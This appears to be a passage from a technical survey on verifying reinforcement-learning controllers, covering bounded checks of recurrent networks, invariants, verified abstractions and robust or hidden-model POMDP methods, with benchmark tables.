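The tests used a pendulum controlled by a network with 16 hidden units. After $n$ steps, the pendulum had to be no more than a certain angle to the left of vertical. For three steps and an angle of $\pi/70$, the solver found a violation. The pendulum started upright and at rest, and the network pushed it in the same direction at every step, so it fell.

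Akintunde and colleagues tried two methods of unrolling the network. The first applies the input weights to all observations at the start, and the second passes each observation along unchanged until the step that uses it. For eight steps, the second method needs 4,970 variables instead of 11,130, because an observation of the pendulum consists of two numbers and its transformed version has 16. The solver took about 0.7 seconds with the second method for each of the four angles tested, compared with between 240 and 693 seconds with the first. In the paper's timings, the second method was slightly slower in several tests with two or three steps, although the paper describes it as better in all cases.

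*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists three limitations of the method: the environment must be linear or have a linear approximation, the number of steps is bounded, and the method had problems scaling in experiments. "Linear" here includes functions made of several linear pieces.

Each action depends on all earlier observations, so the method starts a new unrolling at every step, which is one reason it scales poorly. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) avoids the repeated unrolling by keeping the previous hidden state as a variable and adding only the newest step.

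In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) speed this up by first computing a range for each unit's value. If the range shows that a ReLU is always on or always off, it needs no binary variable. The ranges are sometimes enough to prove the requirement without the solver, but they ignore how the units' values depend on each other.

Their example is a network with two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, which at every step adds $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ to its memory and replaces a negative result by 0. The memory stays at 0 because the second term is never smaller than the first. The solver can prove this because it keeps track of the inputs that the two terms share. A method that bounds the terms separately finds only that the first is at most 1 and the second at least 0, so its upper limit for the memory rises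 by 1 at every step.

The table compares the three methods on a network that lands a spacecraft and has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The requirement limits the lander's angle after a given number of steps. Each range covers three limits. The time limit was 10,000 seconds.

| Steps | Akintunde and colleagues | Hosseini and Lomuscio | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–25 s | 6–7 s | at most 0.1 s |
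| 3 | 414–440 s | 26–29 s | 0.2–15 s |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 s | 78–84 s | 50–56 s |
| 8 | out of time | 336–394 s | 193–287 s |
| 10 | out of time | 1,392–2,241 s | 396–553 s |

Hosseini and colleagues report a speedup of around an order of magnitude over the previous method on longer runs, but the table shows a factor of about four at ten steps. The fastest method still took about eight times as long for ten steps as for five, and at that rate 50 steps would take well over a century.

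A bounded check can also stop too soon. The corridor network would pass a check of all corridors with up to 11 steps, but extending the check to 12 steps would reveal the crash.

Akintunde and colleagues assume a deterministic environment. The later work allows several possible next states but, unlike a probabilistic model checker, assigns them no probabilities, so it can show whether a crash is possible but not how likely it is. Even a perfect policy for the robot in the hall would fail a check that crashes are impossible, because every turn carries a small risk of one. These methods have an advantage over a probabilistic model checker when the environment's state consists of real numbers, such as the angle of a pendulum, because they need no finite list of states.

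### Direct proofs for runs of any length

Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every temporal-logic requirement for these systems once the number of steps is unbounded, though some cases are still solvable. To prove that a safety property always holds, they look for an inductive invariant, which is a set of pairs of environment state and hidden state that contains all starting pairs and that the system can never leave. If every pair in the set is safe, the system is safe forever. To disprove that the system eventually reaches a goal, they look for a run that returns to an earlier pair without reaching the goal, since the system could repeat that loop indefinitely.

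In Cart Pole, Hosseini and colleagues proved that a network with two layers of 16 units keeps the pole balanced indefinitely when the cart starts in the centre with the pole upright. The checks took between 5 and 12 seconds. For a network with a single layer of 32 units, two of the four checks timed out. They replaced the trigonometric functions in Cart Pole's dynamics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the proof applies only to the approximate system unless it also accounts for the approximation error.

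Hosseini and Lomuscio had earlier proposed a simpler test. It collects every action that the network could take after any sequence of safe observations, and checks whether each one is safe in every safe state. A policy that passes is safe, but many safe policies fail. In the corridor, a perfect network turns left or right depending on the cue. The test does not record which turn goes with which cue, so it combines each turn with both versions of the junction and finds a crash.

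### Abstractions with a proven error

Another approach is to make the environment discrete and prove a limit on the error this causes. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) do this for environments with continuous states, without needing the environment's transition probabilities, in *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*. They record runs of a trained policy and use them to train an autoencoder that assigns each state to one of finitely many abstract states. The autoencoder also learns a simplified version of the policy and the transition probabilities between abstract states. Tools such as PRISM and Storm can then analyse the resulting finite model.

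Delgrange and colleagues measure the quality of the abstraction with two average errors. The first is the difference between the real reward and the abstract one. The second is the difference between the distribution over the next abstract state that the real environment produces and the one that the finite model predicts. Both errors are averaged over the states that the simplified policy visits, and both can be estimated from samples with a known confidence.

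A simplified calculation shows how the second error affects a probability. Suppose the two distributions are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart in total variation, and consider a discounted probability of reaching a target, in which a success after $T$ steps counts as $\gamma^T$. Let $D$ be the largest difference between a real state's value and its abstract state's value. One step adds an error of at most $\varepsilon$ to the existing difference and then multiplies the sum by $\gamma$, so

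$$D \le \gamma\,(D + \varepsilon), \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 99, so a guarantee to within 0.05 requires an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0005. The factor has the same effect as the number of steps in the earlier bound, and it grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting also changes the quantity being computed. The corridor network's crash probability is 0.157, but with $\gamma = 0.99$ its discounted crash probability is 0.125, because its crashes happen late. Keeping the discounted probability below a limit therefore does not ensure that the real crash probability is below that limit.

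The method also requires that states sharing an abstract state have the same labels, such as "crash". Rewards must be bounded, and the environment must be ergodic, which here means that under every policy the system keeps revisiting the same set of states. Delgrange and colleagues point out that tasks that restart after every run meet the ergodicity condition.

The guarantee relates the simplified policy's behaviour in the finite model to its behaviour in the real environment. It does not cover the original network, so whether a result for the simplified policy also holds for the network remains open. The theory also deals with policies without memory. In principle, one could treat each pair of environment state and hidden state as a single state and keep the network's own actions. An error bound proven for an abstraction of that system would apply to the network itself, but the abstraction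 would have to cover every dimension of the hidden state.

Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023) extend the approach to partially observable environments in *The Wasserstein Believer*. Their algorithm learns a model of the environment and a rule for updating the agent's belief. They prove guarantees about the quality of these beliefs, and ordinary recurrent networks lack such guarantees. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator can provide and a laboratory robot may get from extra sensors.

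This replaces the recurrent network from the start and gives no results about an existing one. The new policy is also not a finite-state controller, because it takes the real-valued parameters of its belief as input.

### What the controller's guarantee still depends on

If the controller chooses the actions, the environment model still has to be accurate for the check to describe the system that runs. The argument behind the trajectory bound also applies to errors in the model. If each real transition distribution is within 0.001 of the modelled one, a crash probability in the corridor can change by at most about 0.012. Larger errors call for a check against several possible environments.

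The controller's transition table must be complete, and the running software must use the same default entries as the checked version and update the memory at the same point in each step. If the controller makes random choices, the software must draw new random numbers in every run, because restarting the random number generator from the same seed would repeat the same sequence of draws. The observation symbols must mean the same thing in the model and in the real system.

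Finally, the model checker's numbers have to be correct. The usual iterative method can stop too early, and the error can be much larger than it was for the forgetful controller. Suppose a machine runs for a million steps on average and then either crashes or shuts down safely, with equal probability. Its crash probability satisfies

$$x = 0.0000005 + 0.999999\,x, \qquad x = 0.5.$$

The first step changes the value from 0 to 0.0000005. A solver that stops when the change is below one in a million would stop there and report that the machine almost never crashes. A solver that measures the change relative to the current value does better, but with the same threshold it would still stop at about 0.25, half the true probability.

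A sound method computes a lower and an upper bound together. For the forgetful controller in the corridor, the equation was $x = 0.02 + 0.882\,x$. Starting from 0 gives a rising sequence, starting from 1 gives a falling one, and the solution always lies between them. The gap shrinks by a factor of 0.882 at each step. After 56 steps it is below 0.001, so the solution must lie between 0.1693 and 0.1703. As with the ordinary method, the checker must first set the value to 0 for every pair that cannot reach the target, or the upper sequence may never fall.

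Rounding errors in 32-bit arithmetic may also make a network's action or memory probabilities add up to slightly less than 1. If 0.0000001 is missing at every step, almost 10% of the probability is lost after a million steps, and a computed crash probability could be too low by that much. Rescaling each row of the table to add up to 1 fixes this particular error.

Exact fractions remove all rounding errors if the deployed controller uses the same fractions. But the numerators and denominators can become very long during the calculation, which makes large models slow to solve. Reliable upper and lower bounds are enough when a controller's computed crash probability is 0.01 and the limit is 0.05. Exact arithmetic is more useful when the result is very close to the limit, as it is for the robot in the hall.

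## Checking one controller against many possible environments

A computed crash probability is exact only for the probabilities in the model. Suppose the designers of the robot in the hall recorded 1,000 turns towards the dock, of which 40 ended in a crash and 200 in a slip. These counts give the model's probabilities of 0.04 and 0.2, which lead to the computed crash probability of 0.05. But the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate per turn runs from about 0.028 to 0.052, so the robot's overall crash probability could be anywhere from 0.035 to 0.065.

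A designer who is unsure about the model can check the controller against every model that seems possible.

### A finite set of models

*Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) defines a hidden-model POMDP as a finite set of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. Each model $i$ in the set $I$ has its own transition probabilities $T_i$ and rewards $R_i$. One of the models is the true environment for the whole run, but the agent does not know which one.

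Because the models share their actions and observations, the same controller can run in all of them. Its worst-case value is

$$\mathcal{J}^{\pi} = \min_{i \in I} J_i^{\pi},$$

where $J_i^{\pi}$ is the value of controller $\pi$ in model $i$. For costs and crash probabilities, "max" replaces "min".

Suppose the hall floor may be dry, normal or wet, so that the wheels slip with probability 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. Each turn still carries a crash risk of 0.04. The two-node controller crashes with probability 0.044 on the dry floor, 0.05 on the normal floor and 0.08 on the wet floor. Its worst-case crash probability is therefore 0.08, so it fails a limit of 0.05 even though it passes in two of the three models.

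The controller that does best in the worst case can differ from the one that does best on average. Suppose the lamp is broken, and the set contains one model with the dock on the left and one with the dock on the right. A robot that always turns left reaches the dock with probability 0.95 in the first model and never in the second, so its worst-case value is 0. A robot that picks a side at random for every turn has a value of 0.42 in both. Always turning left was the better policy when both sides were equally likely within a single model.

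Memory can help the agent find out which model it is in. In an example by Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, an agent must cross a grid without hitting an obstacle, while wind sometimes blows the agent south. The obstacle is in a different place in each of three models, and the agent can detect only whether it is in the agent's current row. Each controller optimized for one model hits the obstacle at least once on average in at least one of the others. A two-node controller optimized for the worst case uses its memory to infer where the obstacle is, and its expected penalty corresponds to at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle in any of the three models.

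### Infinite sets of models

Robust POMDPs allow infinitely many models. A common version gives an interval for each transition probability, such as 0.028 to 0.052 for a crash, and every choice of probabilities within the intervals defines a possible environment.

Most methods for robust POMDPs assume that the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of all the others. Suppose a robot has to pass through two doorways, exactly one of which has a wet floor. It crashes with probability 0.03 in the wet doorway and 0.01 in the dry one. A hidden-model POMDP describes this with two models, one for each possible location of the wet floor, and the crash probability in both is $1 - 0.97 \times 0.99 \approx 0.040$. If each doorway instead has its own interval from 0.01 to 0.03, the worst case has two wet floors, and the crash probability rises to $1 - 0.97^2 \approx 0.059$. With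 a limit of 0.05, the robot would fail the check against the interval model even though it meets the limit in both possible environments.

These methods also typically let the environment change at every step, which Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues say may be too conservative. However, a finite set of models can only approximate a continuous range of probabilities, and may need many models to do so.

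### Why the controller has to be finite

A finite controller has one product chain for each model in a hidden-model POMDP, and the model checker can compute the controller's value on each chain. The controller's worst-case value is the lowest of these finitely many values. A recurrent network does not have a small product chain even for a single model.

Simulating the network in every model is a poor substitute. One of the benchmarks below has 7,056 models, so simulating each candidate policy 512 times per model would take about 3.6 million runs. The lowest of the 7,056 averages would probably also be lower than the true minimum.

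Even with a finite controller, checking thousands of chains one by one is slow. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues avoid this by combining the models into one. In any given state, an action often has the same effect in many models, so they store each distinct effect only once. Running the controller in this combined model gives a Markov decision process, in which the controller draws each action and the remaining choice is which variant of it takes effect. PAYNT, a synthesis tool based on Storm, then finds the model in which the controller performs worst.

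Such a search can rule out many models at once, as the doorway example illustrates. If each doorway can take either variant, the highest crash probability is 0.059. That figure combines the wet floors of two different models, so it is only an upper bound on the true worst case of 0.040. The bound is enough to clear both models if the limit is 0.06, but it exceeds a limit of 0.05, so the search would then have to split the set and compute a bound for each part. It can discard a part once that part's bound is no higher than the crash probability of a model it has already checked.

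### Robust Lexpop

Hudák and colleagues add this search to Lexpop. Their loop starts with a randomly initialized network and a buffer of randomly chosen models, usually six. It trains the network by reinforcement learning on simulated runs from all the models in the buffer, records the network's behaviour and extracts a controller with Alergia or SIG. PAYNT then searches the full set for the model in which this controller performs worst. The loop adds that model to the buffer and continues training the same network, repeating these steps until an hour has passed.

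In the loop by Carr and colleagues, the counterexample was a set of critical pairs within one model. Here it is an entire model.

Training concentrates on the newest models. Each model gets 0.4 times as many of the 256 parallel simulators as the model added after it. In a long buffer, the newest model gets about 154 simulators and the one before it about 61, while the seventh-newest model's share is less than one. The network may forget how to handle old models, but PAYNT still searches the full set and can find them again.

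The length of each training phase is a compromise. Hudák and colleagues trained for 200 to 400 iterations at the start and 25 to 150 in each later round, depending on the task. Longer phases leave time for fewer rounds and can overfit the network to the models already in the buffer.

### Results against RFPG

The main competitor is RFPG, by Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, which does not use a neural network. It starts with a finite controller whose action and memory probabilities are adjustable parameters. PAYNT finds the model on which the controller performs worst, and RFPG takes ten gradient steps to improve the controller on that model before searching again. Improving the controller on one model can worsen its performance on another, so RFPG returns the best controller from all rounds.

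Both methods had one hour per run and ten runs per task. The table gives interquartile means of the worst-case values, where higher is better. The drone values are probabilities of success, and the others are rewards. The number of states is that of the largest model in the set.

| Task | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop with Alergia (nodes) | Lexpop with SIG (nodes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.24 | 290.17 (7.7) | 294.68 (2.8) |
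| obstacles-8-5 | 380 | 12,000 | −205.05 | −225.98 (2.5) | −218.29 (2.9) |
| netw | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.76 (4.3) | 3.78 (3.0) |
| avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.23 | −161.01 (6.6) | −163.15 (3.0) |
| drone-2-6-1 | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.59 (10.0) |
| avoid-large | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.42 | −172.80 (4.4) | −170.53 (8.8) |
| moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2113.79 | −158.98 (10.1) | −86.86 (5.2) |

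RFPG performed best on rover and obstacles, the two tasks with the fewest states, although they have some of the largest sets of models. The size of each model slows RFPG down, because every gradient step involves the complete state space. Lexpop learns from simulated runs, so it avoids this computation during training.

The largest differences, on the drone and moving-obstacles tasks, come from comparing controllers with unequal memory. RFPG could not finish its first iteration on these tasks with its usual controller size, so Hudák and colleagues reduced its controllers to one node, which left them with no memory. SIG's controllers had up to ten nodes. The values of 0.01 and −2113.79 show that RFPG is impractical at this size, but they don't show how good its controllers would be with more time and memory.

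Avoid-large is a fairer test, since Hudák and colleagues report no such reduction there. Lexpop's advantage is smaller but still statistically significant with either extraction method. On the smaller version of avoid, the advantage is significant only with Alergia, and only barely (p = 0.04). RFPG's best run on that task scored −139.84 and SIG's best scored −140.88, so RFPG can find equally good controllers but does so less reliably.

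### Why extraction loses more here

The network's hidden state must now track both the unobserved part of the environment's state and which model the agent is in. Hudák and colleagues found that this made extraction harder. On avoid-large, the gap between the network and the controller grew as the network improved.

To find out why SIG's discrete controller performed worse than the original network on the models in the buffer, Hudák and colleagues trained a version of SIG without its discrete memory layers. Its recurrent unit passed its real-valued hidden state directly to the next step. This continuous version performed as well as the original network on those models, so the recording contained enough information to imitate the network, and the imitating network was able to learn from it. Hudák and colleagues conclude that the memory limitation caused the gap.

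The test does not show whether ten nodes were too few or whether discrete memory is harder to train. SIG's controllers used 8.8 of their ten nodes on average, which suggests the limit mattered. Repeating the extraction with limits of 20 and 50 nodes would help separate the two explanations. If the gap stayed the same, training would be the more likely cause.

Part of the published gap between the network and the controller comes from measuring them differently, not from extraction. The network's score is an average over simulations in the buffer's models, while the controller's worst-case value is the minimum over the full set of models. Even a perfect copy of the network would usually score lower on the second measure. For avoid-large, Hudák and colleagues therefore also plot the controller's simulated value on the buffer's models, which can be compared directly with the network's score.

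### Worst-case or random models

Finding the worst model takes time that the loop could spend on training. Hudák and colleagues tried adding random models instead on the drone task, but training became unstable, and the controllers' worst-case values fell far below the network's performance on its training models. With worst-case selection, training was more stable and the controllers were considerably better.

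Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the same comparison for RFPG. Random selection was almost as good on the netw task, which has 140 models. On DPM, which has about 131,000, it gave much worse values that fluctuated strongly during training. This is consistent with the odds of drawing a problematic model. If there is only one such model, ten random draws have a 7% chance of including it in a set of 140, but less than a 0.01% chance in a set of 131,000.

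In another experiment, RFPG trained on random subsets of ten models, and the resulting controllers were then checked on the full sets. On DPM, these controllers kept 91% of the value that RFPG achieved with access to the whole set, while the best conventional method trained on the same subsets reached 64%. On *avoid*, training on ten models gave a 23% better result than training on all 1,600, probably because searching the full set leaves less time for gradient steps. A small training set can therefore be enough, but confirming this for a given controller requires checking it on the full set.

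### Pessimistic planning with intervals

*Pessimistic Iterative Planning with RNNs for Robust POMDPs* (Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar loop for robust POMDPs with intervals. The loop starts with one model within the intervals and computes a teacher policy for it. A recurrent network learns to imitate the teacher, and clustering the network's hidden states yields a controller, as an earlier section described. The loop then evaluates the controller against all models within the intervals, constructs one on which the controller performs badly, and computes a new teacher policy for that model.

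The teacher keeps track of the belief $b$, the probability of each state given the history, and chooses the action with the lowest expected cost

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a),$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ if the agent could see the state from then on. The teacher therefore assumes that its uncertainty will disappear after one step, and it has no reason to pay for information. Carr and colleagues had a similar problem with their all-seeing teacher in RockSample. A slightly better approximation, which takes the next observation into account, made no major difference.

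Evaluation uses the product of environment states and memory nodes, with intervals in place of probabilities. For every pair, an imagined opponent chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow:

$$V(\langle s,n\rangle) = C(\langle s,n\rangle) + \max_{P}\sum_{\langle s',n'\rangle} P(\langle s',n'\rangle \mid \langle s,n\rangle)\,V(\langle s',n'\rangle).$$

Here $C$ is the expected cost of the next step.

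The same method gives an upper limit on the robot's crash probability. In the recording of 1,000 turns, the interval for a slip runs from about 0.175 to 0.225. The opponent first makes a crash as likely as possible, at 0.052, then a slip, at 0.225, which leaves 0.723 for reaching the dock. The overall crash probability $x$ satisfies $x = 0.052 + 0.225\,x$, so $x \approx 0.067$. Both intervals contain the true values with at least about 90% confidence, so the upper limit of 0.067 holds with the same confidence.

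In this calculation, the opponent can choose different probabilities for the same state and action depending on the controller's memory node, although a real floor's probabilities don't depend on the controller's memory. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues prove that the result is still an upper bound on the true worst-case cost. A controller that meets a cost limit in this evaluation therefore meets it for every model within the intervals, but one that exceeds the limit here might still meet it in all of those models.

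A linear program produces the model for the next round by choosing one distribution for each state and action, shared by all memory nodes. It weights every node equally, including those the controller rarely uses in that state, so the resulting model is bad for the controller but not necessarily the worst one. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues point out that if the controller is a poor extraction of the network, the new model exposes weaknesses of the controller that may have little to do with the network.

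The experiments applied the method to an aircraft task, in which the agent has to avoid an intruder, and to three grid tasks with moving opponents. The table shows worst-case costs over 20 runs with at most nine memory nodes. The lower bound is the best possible worst-case cost for an agent that sees the full state.

| Task | States | Lower bound | Median run | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 13,552 | 94.24 | 103.30 | 102.03 |
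| Avoid | 10,225 | 18.05 | 18.51 | 18.16 |
| Evade | 4,261 | 31.19 | 37.61 | 36.65 |
| Intercept | 4,802 | 16.99 | 56.20 | 34.95 |

On Avoid, the controllers are close to the optimum, since even an agent that saw everything could reduce the median cost by only 2.5%. The large gap on Intercept is harder to interpret. Some of the extra cost is unavoidable, because the agent has to find another robot before that robot escapes and cannot see the whole grid. But the task also depends on gathering information, which the teacher does badly.

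The comparison method, sequential convex programming, directly optimizes the probabilities in a controller of fixed size. With three nodes, it had a cost of 116.03 on Aircraft and 37.97 on Evade. It was better than the network-based method on Intercept and worse on the other three tasks, though only slightly on Evade. With nine nodes, it was worse on all four, perhaps because the additional parameters led it into poorer local optima. Extra nodes did not hurt the network-based controllers, but the network-based method was slower. Its most computationally intensive configuration took between 42 minutes and almost three hours per run, compared with 15 to 36 minutes for convex programming with three nodes.

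Training on pessimistic models did not always help. The appendix compares it with training only on the model in the middle of the intervals, using quantized bottlenecks for both. Pessimistic training reduced the median worst-case cost from 105.91 to 102.95 on Aircraft and from 110.47 to 79.71 on Intercept, but increased it from 18.83 to 20.19 on Avoid and from 36.64 to 37.96 on Evade.

A worst-case value is valid only if the evaluation considers a strong enough opponent. Krale, Bovy and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Policies for Robust POMDPs*, describe finding such an opponent as computationally challenging and propose benchmarks that a planner cannot solve by assuming a naive one. Simulating a policy against a few hand-picked settings of the probabilities can therefore make the policy look more robust than it is. For finite controllers, the upper bound avoids this error because its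 opponent has more freedom than the real environment.

### When the true environment is not in the set

The worst-case value covers only the models in the set. If the hall's floor is icy and the wheels slip with probability 0.6, the robot's crash probability is 0.10, which is higher than the 0.08 for the worst of the three modelled floors. RFPG's good results on "unseen" models do not show how a controller performs outside the set, because those models were left out of training but belonged to the full set.

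A controller can do worse in an environment that lies between two models than in either model. Suppose a robot has to pass a gate twice, and the gate is open on one side only. The set contains two models, one with the gate always open on the left and one with it always open on the right. A controller that looks at the gate before the first pass and uses the same side for the second never crashes in either model. If the open side is instead chosen at random before each pass, with equal probability, the controller crashes in half of all runs. A robust POMDP with an interval from 0 to 1 for the probability of "open on the left" would include this case.

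If the real environment differs only slightly from one of the models in the set, the bound on model errors from the previous section limits how far the crash probability can exceed the worst-case value.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes how large the errors in a model's observation probabilities can become before a policy's value violates a given limit.

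None of these methods can account for something that the shared states and observations leave out. If the model of the hall has no state in which a person is in the robot's way, changing the probabilities will not add one, so the computed worst case will not include hitting a person.
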